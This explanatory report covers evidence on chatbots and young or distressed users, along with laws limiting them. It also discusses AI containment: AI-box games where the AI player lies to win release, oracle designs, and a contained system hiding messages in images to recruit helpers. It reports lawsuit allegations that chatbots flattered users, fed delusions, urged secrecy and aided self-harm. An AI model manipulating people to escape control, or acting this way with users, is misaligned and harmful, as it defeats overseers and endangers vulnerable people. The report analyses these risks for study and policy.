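- A larger survey of almost 11,000 people of the same age, which Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, cites, found that 25% had used one for mental health support.
- The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

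JED's question is broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary worry. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be all right. His case is very different from that of a child asking a chatbot about suicide, but both would count as turning to AI under stress.

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In the Common Sense survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. JED found that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts.

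JED's head of research told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to the distress or distressed students are more likely to turn to AI. The link with past suicide attempts is especially hard to interpret, because an attempt may have happened before the child first used a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the effect may run both ways. She bases this on other researchers' preliminary data, which suggest that unhappy children seek out AI and that using it may then make them feel worse.

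The evidence that chatbots expose children to unsuitable material is more direct. In the Common Sense survey, 17% of the children who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of these children had told a trusted adult. The question didn't measure how serious the material was. Common Sense Media also tested companion chatbots in 2025 and found that some gave advice that could have been deadly if followed, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

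Most published clinical evidence on children comes from single cases. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations after seven days without sleep. Her parents found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months, and some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and doctors searched extensively for a physical illness. The chatbot's replies were false and harmful, but the case doesn't show how much of her illness they caused.

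### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known cases of harm to children come from American lawsuits, and a complaint gives only one side's account. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a fictional character and presented itself as a romantic partner, and that the company had designed the chatbot to keep him talking.

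In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution, and allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. In making this ruling, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so the courts never decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

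Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

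Much of both accounts could be true. A chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between, and it could make a boy who was already suicidal worse. A court would have to decide what would probably have happened without ChatGPT, a question researchers can't answer from the medical studies.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The suits cover adults as well as children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

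*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Florida had sued OpenAI in June and that the company also faces dozens of private suits. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

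OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and separate protections for teenagers. It told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. A low average doesn't rule out heavy use by a few teenagers, who are the main concern here. If 98 teenagers in 100 spent 10 minutes a day and the other two spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

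Even if the states win, the verdicts may not settle whether ChatGPT makes people ill. The states are suing under consumer protection law, where they can generally win by showing that a company misled its customers about a product's safety, which is easier than proving what caused a particular death.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Several trials have found that chatbots can relieve distress, at least in adults. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list.

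Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among people given the Therabot chatbot, and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is the best estimate of the chatbot's effect, which is substantial. The widely reported 51% cut in depression compares Therabot users only with their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

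Staff in the Therabot trial read the messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Therabot's success is therefore good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can treat moderate distress, but it can't show that such a chatbot is safe for the patients in the Danish and Vanderbilt records.

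A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get nothing. In a larger trial, researchers at the company Limbic gave 540 adults either its AI therapy app or a digital workbook of similar exercises. People used the app more often and for longer, but symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups. The exercises may account for much of the benefit, and the chatbot may mainly lead people to do them.

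There is some evidence that general-purpose and companion chatbots help people too. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, though they mostly measured this soon after the conversation. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They might have recovered without it, but it would be inconsistent to dismiss their accounts while accepting similar accounts of harm. The Danish researchers also found patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

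Older studies of therapy chatbots often tested systems that work differently from ChatGPT. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that the original chatbots follow fixed rules to produce their replies. Such a program can't invent a conspiracy or improvise a romance, so a good safety record for one is weak evidence that ChatGPT is safe.

Diel and colleagues point out that reviews of the benefits mostly cover chatbots built or adapted for mental health, often with clinicians supervising, while much of the reported harm comes from people using ordinary chatbots alone. Evidence of benefit in the first setting can't simply cancel out evidence of harm in the second. The second setting is also more common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of American adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

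Most evidence that chatbots benefit children is the children's own opinion. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports on a survey of young Americans, including adults up to 21, in which 19.2% had used chatbots for mental health advice. In a similar survey published in 2025, about 93% of those who had sought such advice found it helpful. People can like bad advice, especially from a sycophantic chatbot, but some of the help is plainly useful. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that when she feels overwhelmed, a chatbot helps her decide which task to do first.

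The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) found that 12% of young people with mental health difficulties had used generative AI for support. Their reactions suggested both benefits and risks.

### Who is most at risk?

The evidence that chatbots cause harm is strongest for adults with delusions. Developers have acknowledged that their chatbots can be sycophantic, simulations have reproduced this behavior, and psychiatrists in two countries have independently recorded patients whose delusions grew as they used a chatbot. No trial has confirmed that chatbots cause this harm, and none is likely to, because researchers can't ethically assign psychotic patients to a chatbot that agrees with them. The danger seems greatest early in the illness and during mania.

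Whether chatbots help or harm suicidal people overall is much less certain. Some chatbots have given dangerous replies, and some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. National statistics are too crude to show which effect is larger. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States, so 50 deaths caused or prevented by chatbots would change the total by 0.1%, far less than it normally varies from year to year.

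Lonely children and heavy users seem to be the most vulnerable young people, but the evidence comes from surveys that can't separate cause from effect. Studies of patient records are little help, since the youngest of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt was 17. The average effect on children could be close to zero while a few are seriously harmed, and a survey of a thousand children would probably miss those few.

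## Do limits on children's and distressed people's use protect them?

Limits on chatbots probably spare some children the worst replies, but no published research appears to have measured whether they reduce self-harm, delusions or loneliness. Several of the laws are recent, and the strictest American ones start in 2027. Changing how a chatbot treats children is easier to defend than shutting out adults in distress. Companies can estimate a user's age with moderate accuracy, but most of the people a suicide detector flags will not be suicidal.

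A company or government can keep minors off a chatbot, remove some of its features for them, forbid AI therapy, or point users who seem to be in trouble towards human help. The main laws mix these approaches:

| Law | In force | Who it covers | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, AI therapy | August 2025 | Everyone in the state | No therapy by AI; therapists may use it for records and paperwork |
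| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | A plan for suicidal messages; break reminders for minors every three hours |
| China, human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Users of emotional AI services, especially minors | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age is unchecked | Twelve kinds of feature banned |
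| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors | Time limits, risk assessments and audits |

### Keeping minors out

In October 2025, Character.AI, the companion chatbot service that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit to make the change less abrupt. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos.

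A company that bars minors doesn't have to work out which conversations would harm them, but it also blocks the harmless ones. California came close to requiring this with the Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it might unintentionally ban the products for minors altogether. He had a point, because nearly any language model can produce a harmful reply if somebody tries for long enough. A test based on what a model could do, rather than what it tends to do, would exclude almost all of them.

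China prohibits providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. In the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking in a continuing emotional interaction. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other services of this kind to a child under 14, according to Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools.

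### Removing features in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. It covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, including ChatGPT, unless the system serves only certain narrow purposes such as customer service. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not provide to minors:

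- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting replies as its own opinions, or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- misleading minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
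- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- putting engagement ahead of the system's own safety guardrails
- sexually explicit material
- any other simulation of companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully collected data and any algorithm trained on it. The law gives families no new right to sue.

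Several of these bans match the suspected causes of harm, especially sycophancy and encouragement to keep secrets. Others cover ordinary conversation. A chatbot that tells a student "I think your second paragraph is weaker" is arguably giving a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, similarly told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

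New York's ban on using earlier information could make a chatbot less safe. If a 15-year-old mentions suicide on Monday and writes on Tuesday that nothing matters any more, the second message is much more worrying given the first. New York's text has no exception that would clearly let the chatbot connect them. California's 2026 law also switches off memory for children by default, but it exempts information "necessary to ensure the child's safety".

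### California's time limits and audits

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill and said it preserves "continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A company that wants teenage customers has good reason to prefer such rules to a ban.

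The law, whose text CalMatters (2026) published, limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off notifications. Only a parent can change these defaults, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can. This protects a child whose parents take no interest, but a child with no adult to turn to can't get more time.

In California, companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from doing fourteen things with children. These include expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, claiming to be conscious, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This wording suits language models better than New York's, because a model's replies vary and no developer can guarantee that it will never flatter a child. A Californian court would ask whether the company had made a reasonable effort to prevent flattery, whereas a single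 flattering reply might violate New York's text.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company has to assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor has to check compliance by 2029 and every two years afterwards, though companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The public gets a summary of the audit report, but the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

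SB 1119 also repeals the special protections for minors in California's 2025 law. Ordinary California laws take effect on 1 January, but the new default settings start only in July, so for six months neither set of rules appears to apply.

*AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a twin bill, reports that some opponents thought the requirements were too expensive for start-ups, while others thought they did too little.

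### Forbidding AI therapy

Illinois instead restricted therapy for people of all ages. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, keep notes or analyse anonymised records, but they may use it to record or transcribe a session only if the patient agrees in writing. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. The regulator, IDFPR (2025), can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000.

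The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't "purport to offer therapy", so a company faces the most legal risk if it describes its product as therapy. People in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about their depression because OpenAI doesn't sell it as a therapist. But a product like Therabot, which reduced depression in a supervised trial, would have trouble operating there without a therapist conducting the treatment. The makers of Ash, another mental health chatbot, blocked users in Illinois and complained that the law left general chatbots unrestricted.

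The Illinois law protects people from paying for a "therapist" with no training and no legal duty towards them. It would protect more people if it allowed products that have passed a proper trial. California's SB 1119 does this for children by letting a chatbot treat a mental health problem if the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. Utah's 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human and restricts what companies do with users' data.

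### Pointing people towards help

The California Legislature's law *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companies to have a plan for handling suicidal messages before a companion chatbot may talk to anyone. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

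SB 1119 goes further for children in a "credible and imminent" crisis. Companies must either notify a parent whose account is linked, provided this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher describes the bill as requiring companies to alert parents, but they can choose the crisis line instead. If a company learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

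In September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory. Parents can't read the conversations, but if the software detects signs of acute distress, a small team reviews them and may alert the parent. When a Washington Post columnist tried the controls that October, he got round them within minutes, and an alert about a simulated conversation on self-harm took about a day to arrive, which is far too slow for an emergency.

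China's draft rules of December 2025 were more demanding. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a duty to detect distress, have a person take over the conversation, and contact a guardian.

### How a company works out a user's age

Age limits depend on age assurance, and each method makes different mistakes.

The easiest way to check a user's age is to ask, but many children give a false answer. In 2022 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it, because they had given a false date of birth. New York's law therefore accepts a user's stated age only if they say they are a minor.

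A company can also use software to estimate a user's age from a photograph of their face. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs on several kinds of photograph. On visa photographs, the most accurate program was off by an average of 3.1 years. An error of that size could let a 16-year-old pass as an adult. Companies can reduce this risk by accepting only users whose estimated age is 25 or older, but then many people aged 18 to 24 have to prove their age in another way.

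In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from how old their account is, when and how they use it, and the age they gave. If the system classifies a user as under 18, or can't determine their age, ChatGPT switches to its settings for teenagers. An adult can reverse this with a selfie or an identity document. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

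Identity documents are the most reliable proof of age if they belong to the person using them, but they are also the most dangerous if leaked. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Many of these users had sent them to appeal against a decision about their age.

California's method in SB 1119 reveals much less about users. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters an age, and apps receive only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so no company has to collect a passport or a face scan. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered, and a child using a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult. A company can avoid checking ages if it gives every user the child protections.

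New York's requirements intrude more on users' privacy than California's but should be harder to evade. Companies must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either require no government document or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must then delete the information immediately, with narrow exceptions. If companies obey, the deletion rule would greatly reduce the damage from a breach like Discord's.

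### Why distress is harder to detect than age

Suicidal feelings are harder to check for than age, which changes slowly and appears on documents. They can come and go within hours, and people often hide them.

The problem is much worse when few users are at risk. A detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. The table shows results for a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity applied to a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, matching OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning. It also shows results for an equally accurate age detector applied to a million users, of whom 10% are minors (an invented share).

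| | Suicide risk, 0.15% of users | Under 18, 10% of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the group | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,425 | 95,000 |
| Missed | 75 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 1 in 8 | About 9 in 10 |

The two detectors wrongly flag nearly the same number of people. But so few people are at risk of suicide that the suicide-risk detector's false flags far outnumber its true ones.

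A company can demand stronger evidence before flagging a user, but it will miss more people at risk. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 70%, about half of the flags would be correct, but the company would miss 450 people at risk instead of 75.

Real detectors may well be less accurate than the one in the table. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical models that predict suicide from sources such as medical records. They found that usually no more than 1 in 100 of the people the models marked as high-risk later died by suicide. Recognising a crisis that somebody is describing is easier than predicting a death months ahead, so the comparison slightly understates how well chatbots could do, but many people in a crisis never describe it.

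### A ban and an offer of help

One flag in eight is correct, so the company flags seven people by mistake for every person it flags correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on what the company does next. An intervention is worthwhile only if it helps the correctly flagged person more than seven times as much as it harms each of the others.

Offering help passes this test easily. Seven people are briefly irritated by a helpline number they didn't need, and an eighth sees one that might save their life. The company could also have a more careful model answer the flagged conversations, which the seven might not notice.

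Locking people out of the chatbot would probably fail to protect them. Of eight people locked out, seven would lose the service for no reason, perhaps after discussing a novel or a bereavement. The eighth would lose it during a crisis, and might have nobody else awake to talk to. Ending the conversation could do a lot of good if the chatbot was reinforcing a delusion. But a company that can detect this should first stop the chatbot from agreeing with the delusion, which helps the user without cutting them off.

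Telling a parent or the police falls somewhere in between. A worried phone call may be only embarrassing, but a police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and a hostile parent can make a child's situation worse. Human reviewers can remove many of the false flags first, but with 800 million weekly users, the detector in the table would raise about 9 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 19,000 people working full time. A company would therefore have to limit human review to a small share of cases, such as children's accounts or the most explicit messages.

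Drastic responses also make suicide risk harder to detect. Once users learn that mentioning suicide gets them locked out or reported, some will stop mentioning it, and they may be the ones who most need to talk.

The best evidence on offering help comes from a 2019 trial by Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues. They studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts had been flagged by a machine-learning program as signs of a crisis. All of them got referrals to crisis services, and a randomly chosen half also got a short exercise that addressed their reasons for not using the referrals. Only 22% said they were very likely to use them, and one of the most common reasons for not doing so was that they "just want to chat". Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the exercise increased the use of crisis services by 23%. Fewer than half answered, and they reported their own use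 of the services. Still, the result suggests that giving people only a phone number helps a minority of them, and that a chatbot could do better by asking what is stopping the person from calling.

### Losing the only listener

Supporters of limits argue that children shouldn't have to protect themselves from products designed to hold their attention. A 13-year-old can't be expected to recognise sycophancy, and companies released companion chatbots before anyone had tested their effects on children. Common Sense Media found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly (reported in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). At that scale, even a rare harm would affect many children.

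The evidence that the average child suffers harm is weak. But society usually asks the makers of medicines and toys to show that their products are safe before children use them. The same standard is reasonable for a product that imitates a boyfriend, since a child loses little by going without the product.

The case for limiting chatbots that simply listen is much weaker. In a 2019 analysis of a national survey, Daniel Whitney and Mark Peterson found that about half of American children with a treatable mental health condition had received no treatment from a professional in the previous year. Many children who confide in a chatbot may have nobody better to talk to, and some can't safely tell their parents what is wrong. So California's exception for children whom a notification might endanger is essential, though a company will often have no way of knowing that a home is violent.

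Removing an AI companion can itself cause distress. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become somebody else, and that this feeling was associated with mourning. The users were adults, but a teenager who has confided in a character for a year might take the loss at least as hard. A company that ends a service should do it gradually, as Character.AI tried to, and tell users where they can find human support.

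Critics also fear that feature bans will take away useful tools along with harmful ones. The industry group Tech:NYC argues that New York's law could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made a similar objection to an earlier version of the bill. The final law exempts tools for research, technical assistance or greater efficiency, but only if they can't discuss anything else, so a general chatbot that helps with algebra doesn't qualify. Such a chatbot may still teach algebra as long as it doesn't flatter the student or pose as a friend, and a good tutor doesn't need to do either. The greater danger is that companies will block minors altogether because they can't reliably meet the law's vaguer requirements.

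### Adults, privacy and free speech

New York's law requires companies to withhold the banned features from every user whose age has not been checked (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). Companies must either remove these features for everyone or find out who is an adult (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). A 40-year-old who wants a chatbot with opinions may have to scan his face first. People who discuss an illness or an affair with a chatbot have a strong reason not to give the same company proof of their identity.

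This objection is stronger against document checks than against a signal from the phone, which reveals to the company only that the user is an adult. An adult who finds even that intrusive can still use the restricted version. In California, though, that version could have a two-hour daily limit if the company chose to treat all its users as children.

American courts will probably have to decide how far these laws can go. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because games are protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Under the 2025 ruling, a ban on sexual conversations with children looks likely to be upheld, but a ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" is closer to the video game ban, unless courts decide that a chatbot's replies are a product's behaviour and not anyone's speech.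 The judge in Garcia's case left that question open, and no higher court has settled it.

Distressed adults have a claim to autonomy that children don't. A person with depression is still entitled to decide whom to talk to, and some patients in the Danish records found chatbots helpful. A ban based on a diagnosis would also give people a reason to hide the diagnosis. The difficult cases are mania and psychosis, which can damage the judgement that autonomy depends on. Psychiatrists sometimes ask patients to write down, while they are well, what they want to happen if they become ill. A chatbot company could offer the same choice, for example by letting users name a friend for it to contact if they stop sleeping and start writing about secret messages.

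### Do people simply go elsewhere?

A limit does no good if children move to a service with fewer safeguards. The best evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues examined internet searches in American states that had introduced these checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for tools that can get round the checks rose by 24%. The figures include adults and measure searches rather than visits, but they suggest that much of the demand moved elsewhere.

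A lonely teenager who is shut out of one companion chatbot can easily find another, although one who is attached to a particular character might not switch, because other sites don't have it. Small foreign services are less likely than OpenAI to check ages or respond to a suicidal message. Regulators can reduce the move to these services by leaving mainstream chatbots useful to teenagers, which favours removing harmful features over keeping minors out.

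Time limits have a discouraging record in online gaming. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and reported in 2023 no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. They couldn't separate children from adults, so they might have missed a fall among children. China tightened the limits in 2021, after the period they studied. Limits also depend on companies to enforce them. According to Huanqiu's commentary, the modes for minors in Chinese AI apps have often been a formality that teenagers can easily get round.

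From July 2027, companies in California will have to report to officials how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The count will rise if a detector becomes more sensitive, if it makes more mistakes or if more users are in trouble, so it can't show whether anyone was helped. To find that out, researchers would have to follow up the people referred, as they did in the Koko trial. Companies could also introduce some limits at different times for randomly chosen groups of teenagers, and compare how the groups sleep, socialise and feel. Neither state's law requires them to do this.

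## Can an AI system's influence over people defeat technical isolation?

In principle it can, because an isolated system is useful only if people read its output and act on it. No AI system is publicly known to have persuaded an operator to connect it to the outside world. But experiments in 2026 found that AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, at least in text. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting what a system can say, though the strictest limits remove most of its value.

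### Why people count as a form of access

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes a hypothetical AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to use its answers to build new technology. If no human could have invented that technology, Alice will have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will be acting in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this can happen without the AI manipulating her. Alice could follow every rule and still build something harmful, so training her to resist persuasion would solve only part of the problem.

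Laboratories have fewer people to protect from trickery than ordinary companies with thousands of employees. Babcock and colleagues note that only a few people need to talk to a contained system, so a developer can screen and train them carefully. But a very capable system could concentrate on those few. It might also get a message to someone else, for example by hiding it in an image, and that person could help it by doing something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a cable.

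### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to test the common reply that a person could always just say no. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky wrote down these rules after the second game:

- The AI player may use any argument, including lies, but can't offer real money or make real threats.
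- Only a deliberate release counts, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including by ignoring logic.
- The AI player decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has supplied one.
- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

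Nathan Russell released the AI in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July with $20 at stake. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three later games against people who offered much larger stakes, sometimes thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when losing.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read one and decide that they would have resisted. This also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. He says only that he used no special trick. The stakes are also uncertain, because under the 2002 rules Yudkowsky would pay if he failed, while the online supplement to his 2025 book describes a bet in which the gatekeeper risked $20 and he risked nothing. The supplement mentions one win but neither of the losses.

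Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He played the AI in all five games, and most of the gatekeepers who gave in had little to lose. The rules also helped him, because a real operator could stop talking, ask a colleague or refuse to believe in the cure for cancer. But a superintelligent AI would presumably argue better than he did. Other people have since played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes one gatekeeper's loss. The games show that confident people sometimes give in, so an operator's confidence is a poor safeguard, but they can't show how often a trained operator would give in to a real AI.

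A laboratory can also avoid the situation that the game assumes, in which the person who talks to the AI has sole power to release it. It could give the operators no control over the network and have a second person, who sees the request but not the conversation, decide whether to approve it.

### Limiting what the system can say

An AI that can answer only "yes" or "no" has little opportunity to persuade anyone. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) extend this idea by having an oracle (a system that only answers questions) choose from a list of answers people already consider safe. Choosing one of 1,024 answers conveys 10 bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. A 300-word reply conveys about 1,500 bits, if English carries roughly one bit per letter, as the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated.

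Limiting an oracle to a list of safe answers isn't enough if it plans ahead, because it could spread a harmful message over several harmless answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore reward it for each answer separately. They also warn against asking two oracles for half an answer each, since two safe halves might be dangerous together.

Even a short answer can change what it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with it as follows:

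1. The oracle predicts a number, such as a company's profit.
2. Usually, the system then shuts down the oracle without a reward, and people read the prediction.
3. Occasionally and at random, the system hides the prediction from everyone, waits for the true figure, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. If it predicts *o* and the true figure is *F*, its reward when the answer is hidden can be −(*F* − *o*)². Its average reward is highest when *o* is the expected value of *F* given that nobody sees the prediction.

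Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on invented companies. One company makes a profit of 6 if no forecast is published, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o* if a forecast of *o* is published. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 once that forecast is published. An oracle rewarded for being right about the published case would do better to predict 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make it true. The counterfactual design removes this incentive to steer events, but its forecasts can be wrong whenever people act on them.

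The counterfactual oracle also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check later. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, researchers would have to be ready to test the treatment whenever the system hid the oracle's answer. An oracle that chooses from a safe list avoids this problem because people can judge its answers themselves, but it has little room to explain its reasons. The counterfactual oracle can write at any length, but an automatic system would struggle to score most long answers.

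Mathematics is an exception because a simple program can check a formal proof of any length, so the operators need to learn only that the theorem is true. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles restricted to mathematics, but few other subjects have a checker like this.

Babcock and colleagues describe a heavy form of containment in which an AI system can give only a few yes-or-no answers, which are securely shuffled before anyone reads them. They expected competing developers to reject such burdensome measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. Developers have indeed avoided such limits, and the leading chatbots write as much as their users want.

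### How persuasive are current systems?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI systems and several groups of people were. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

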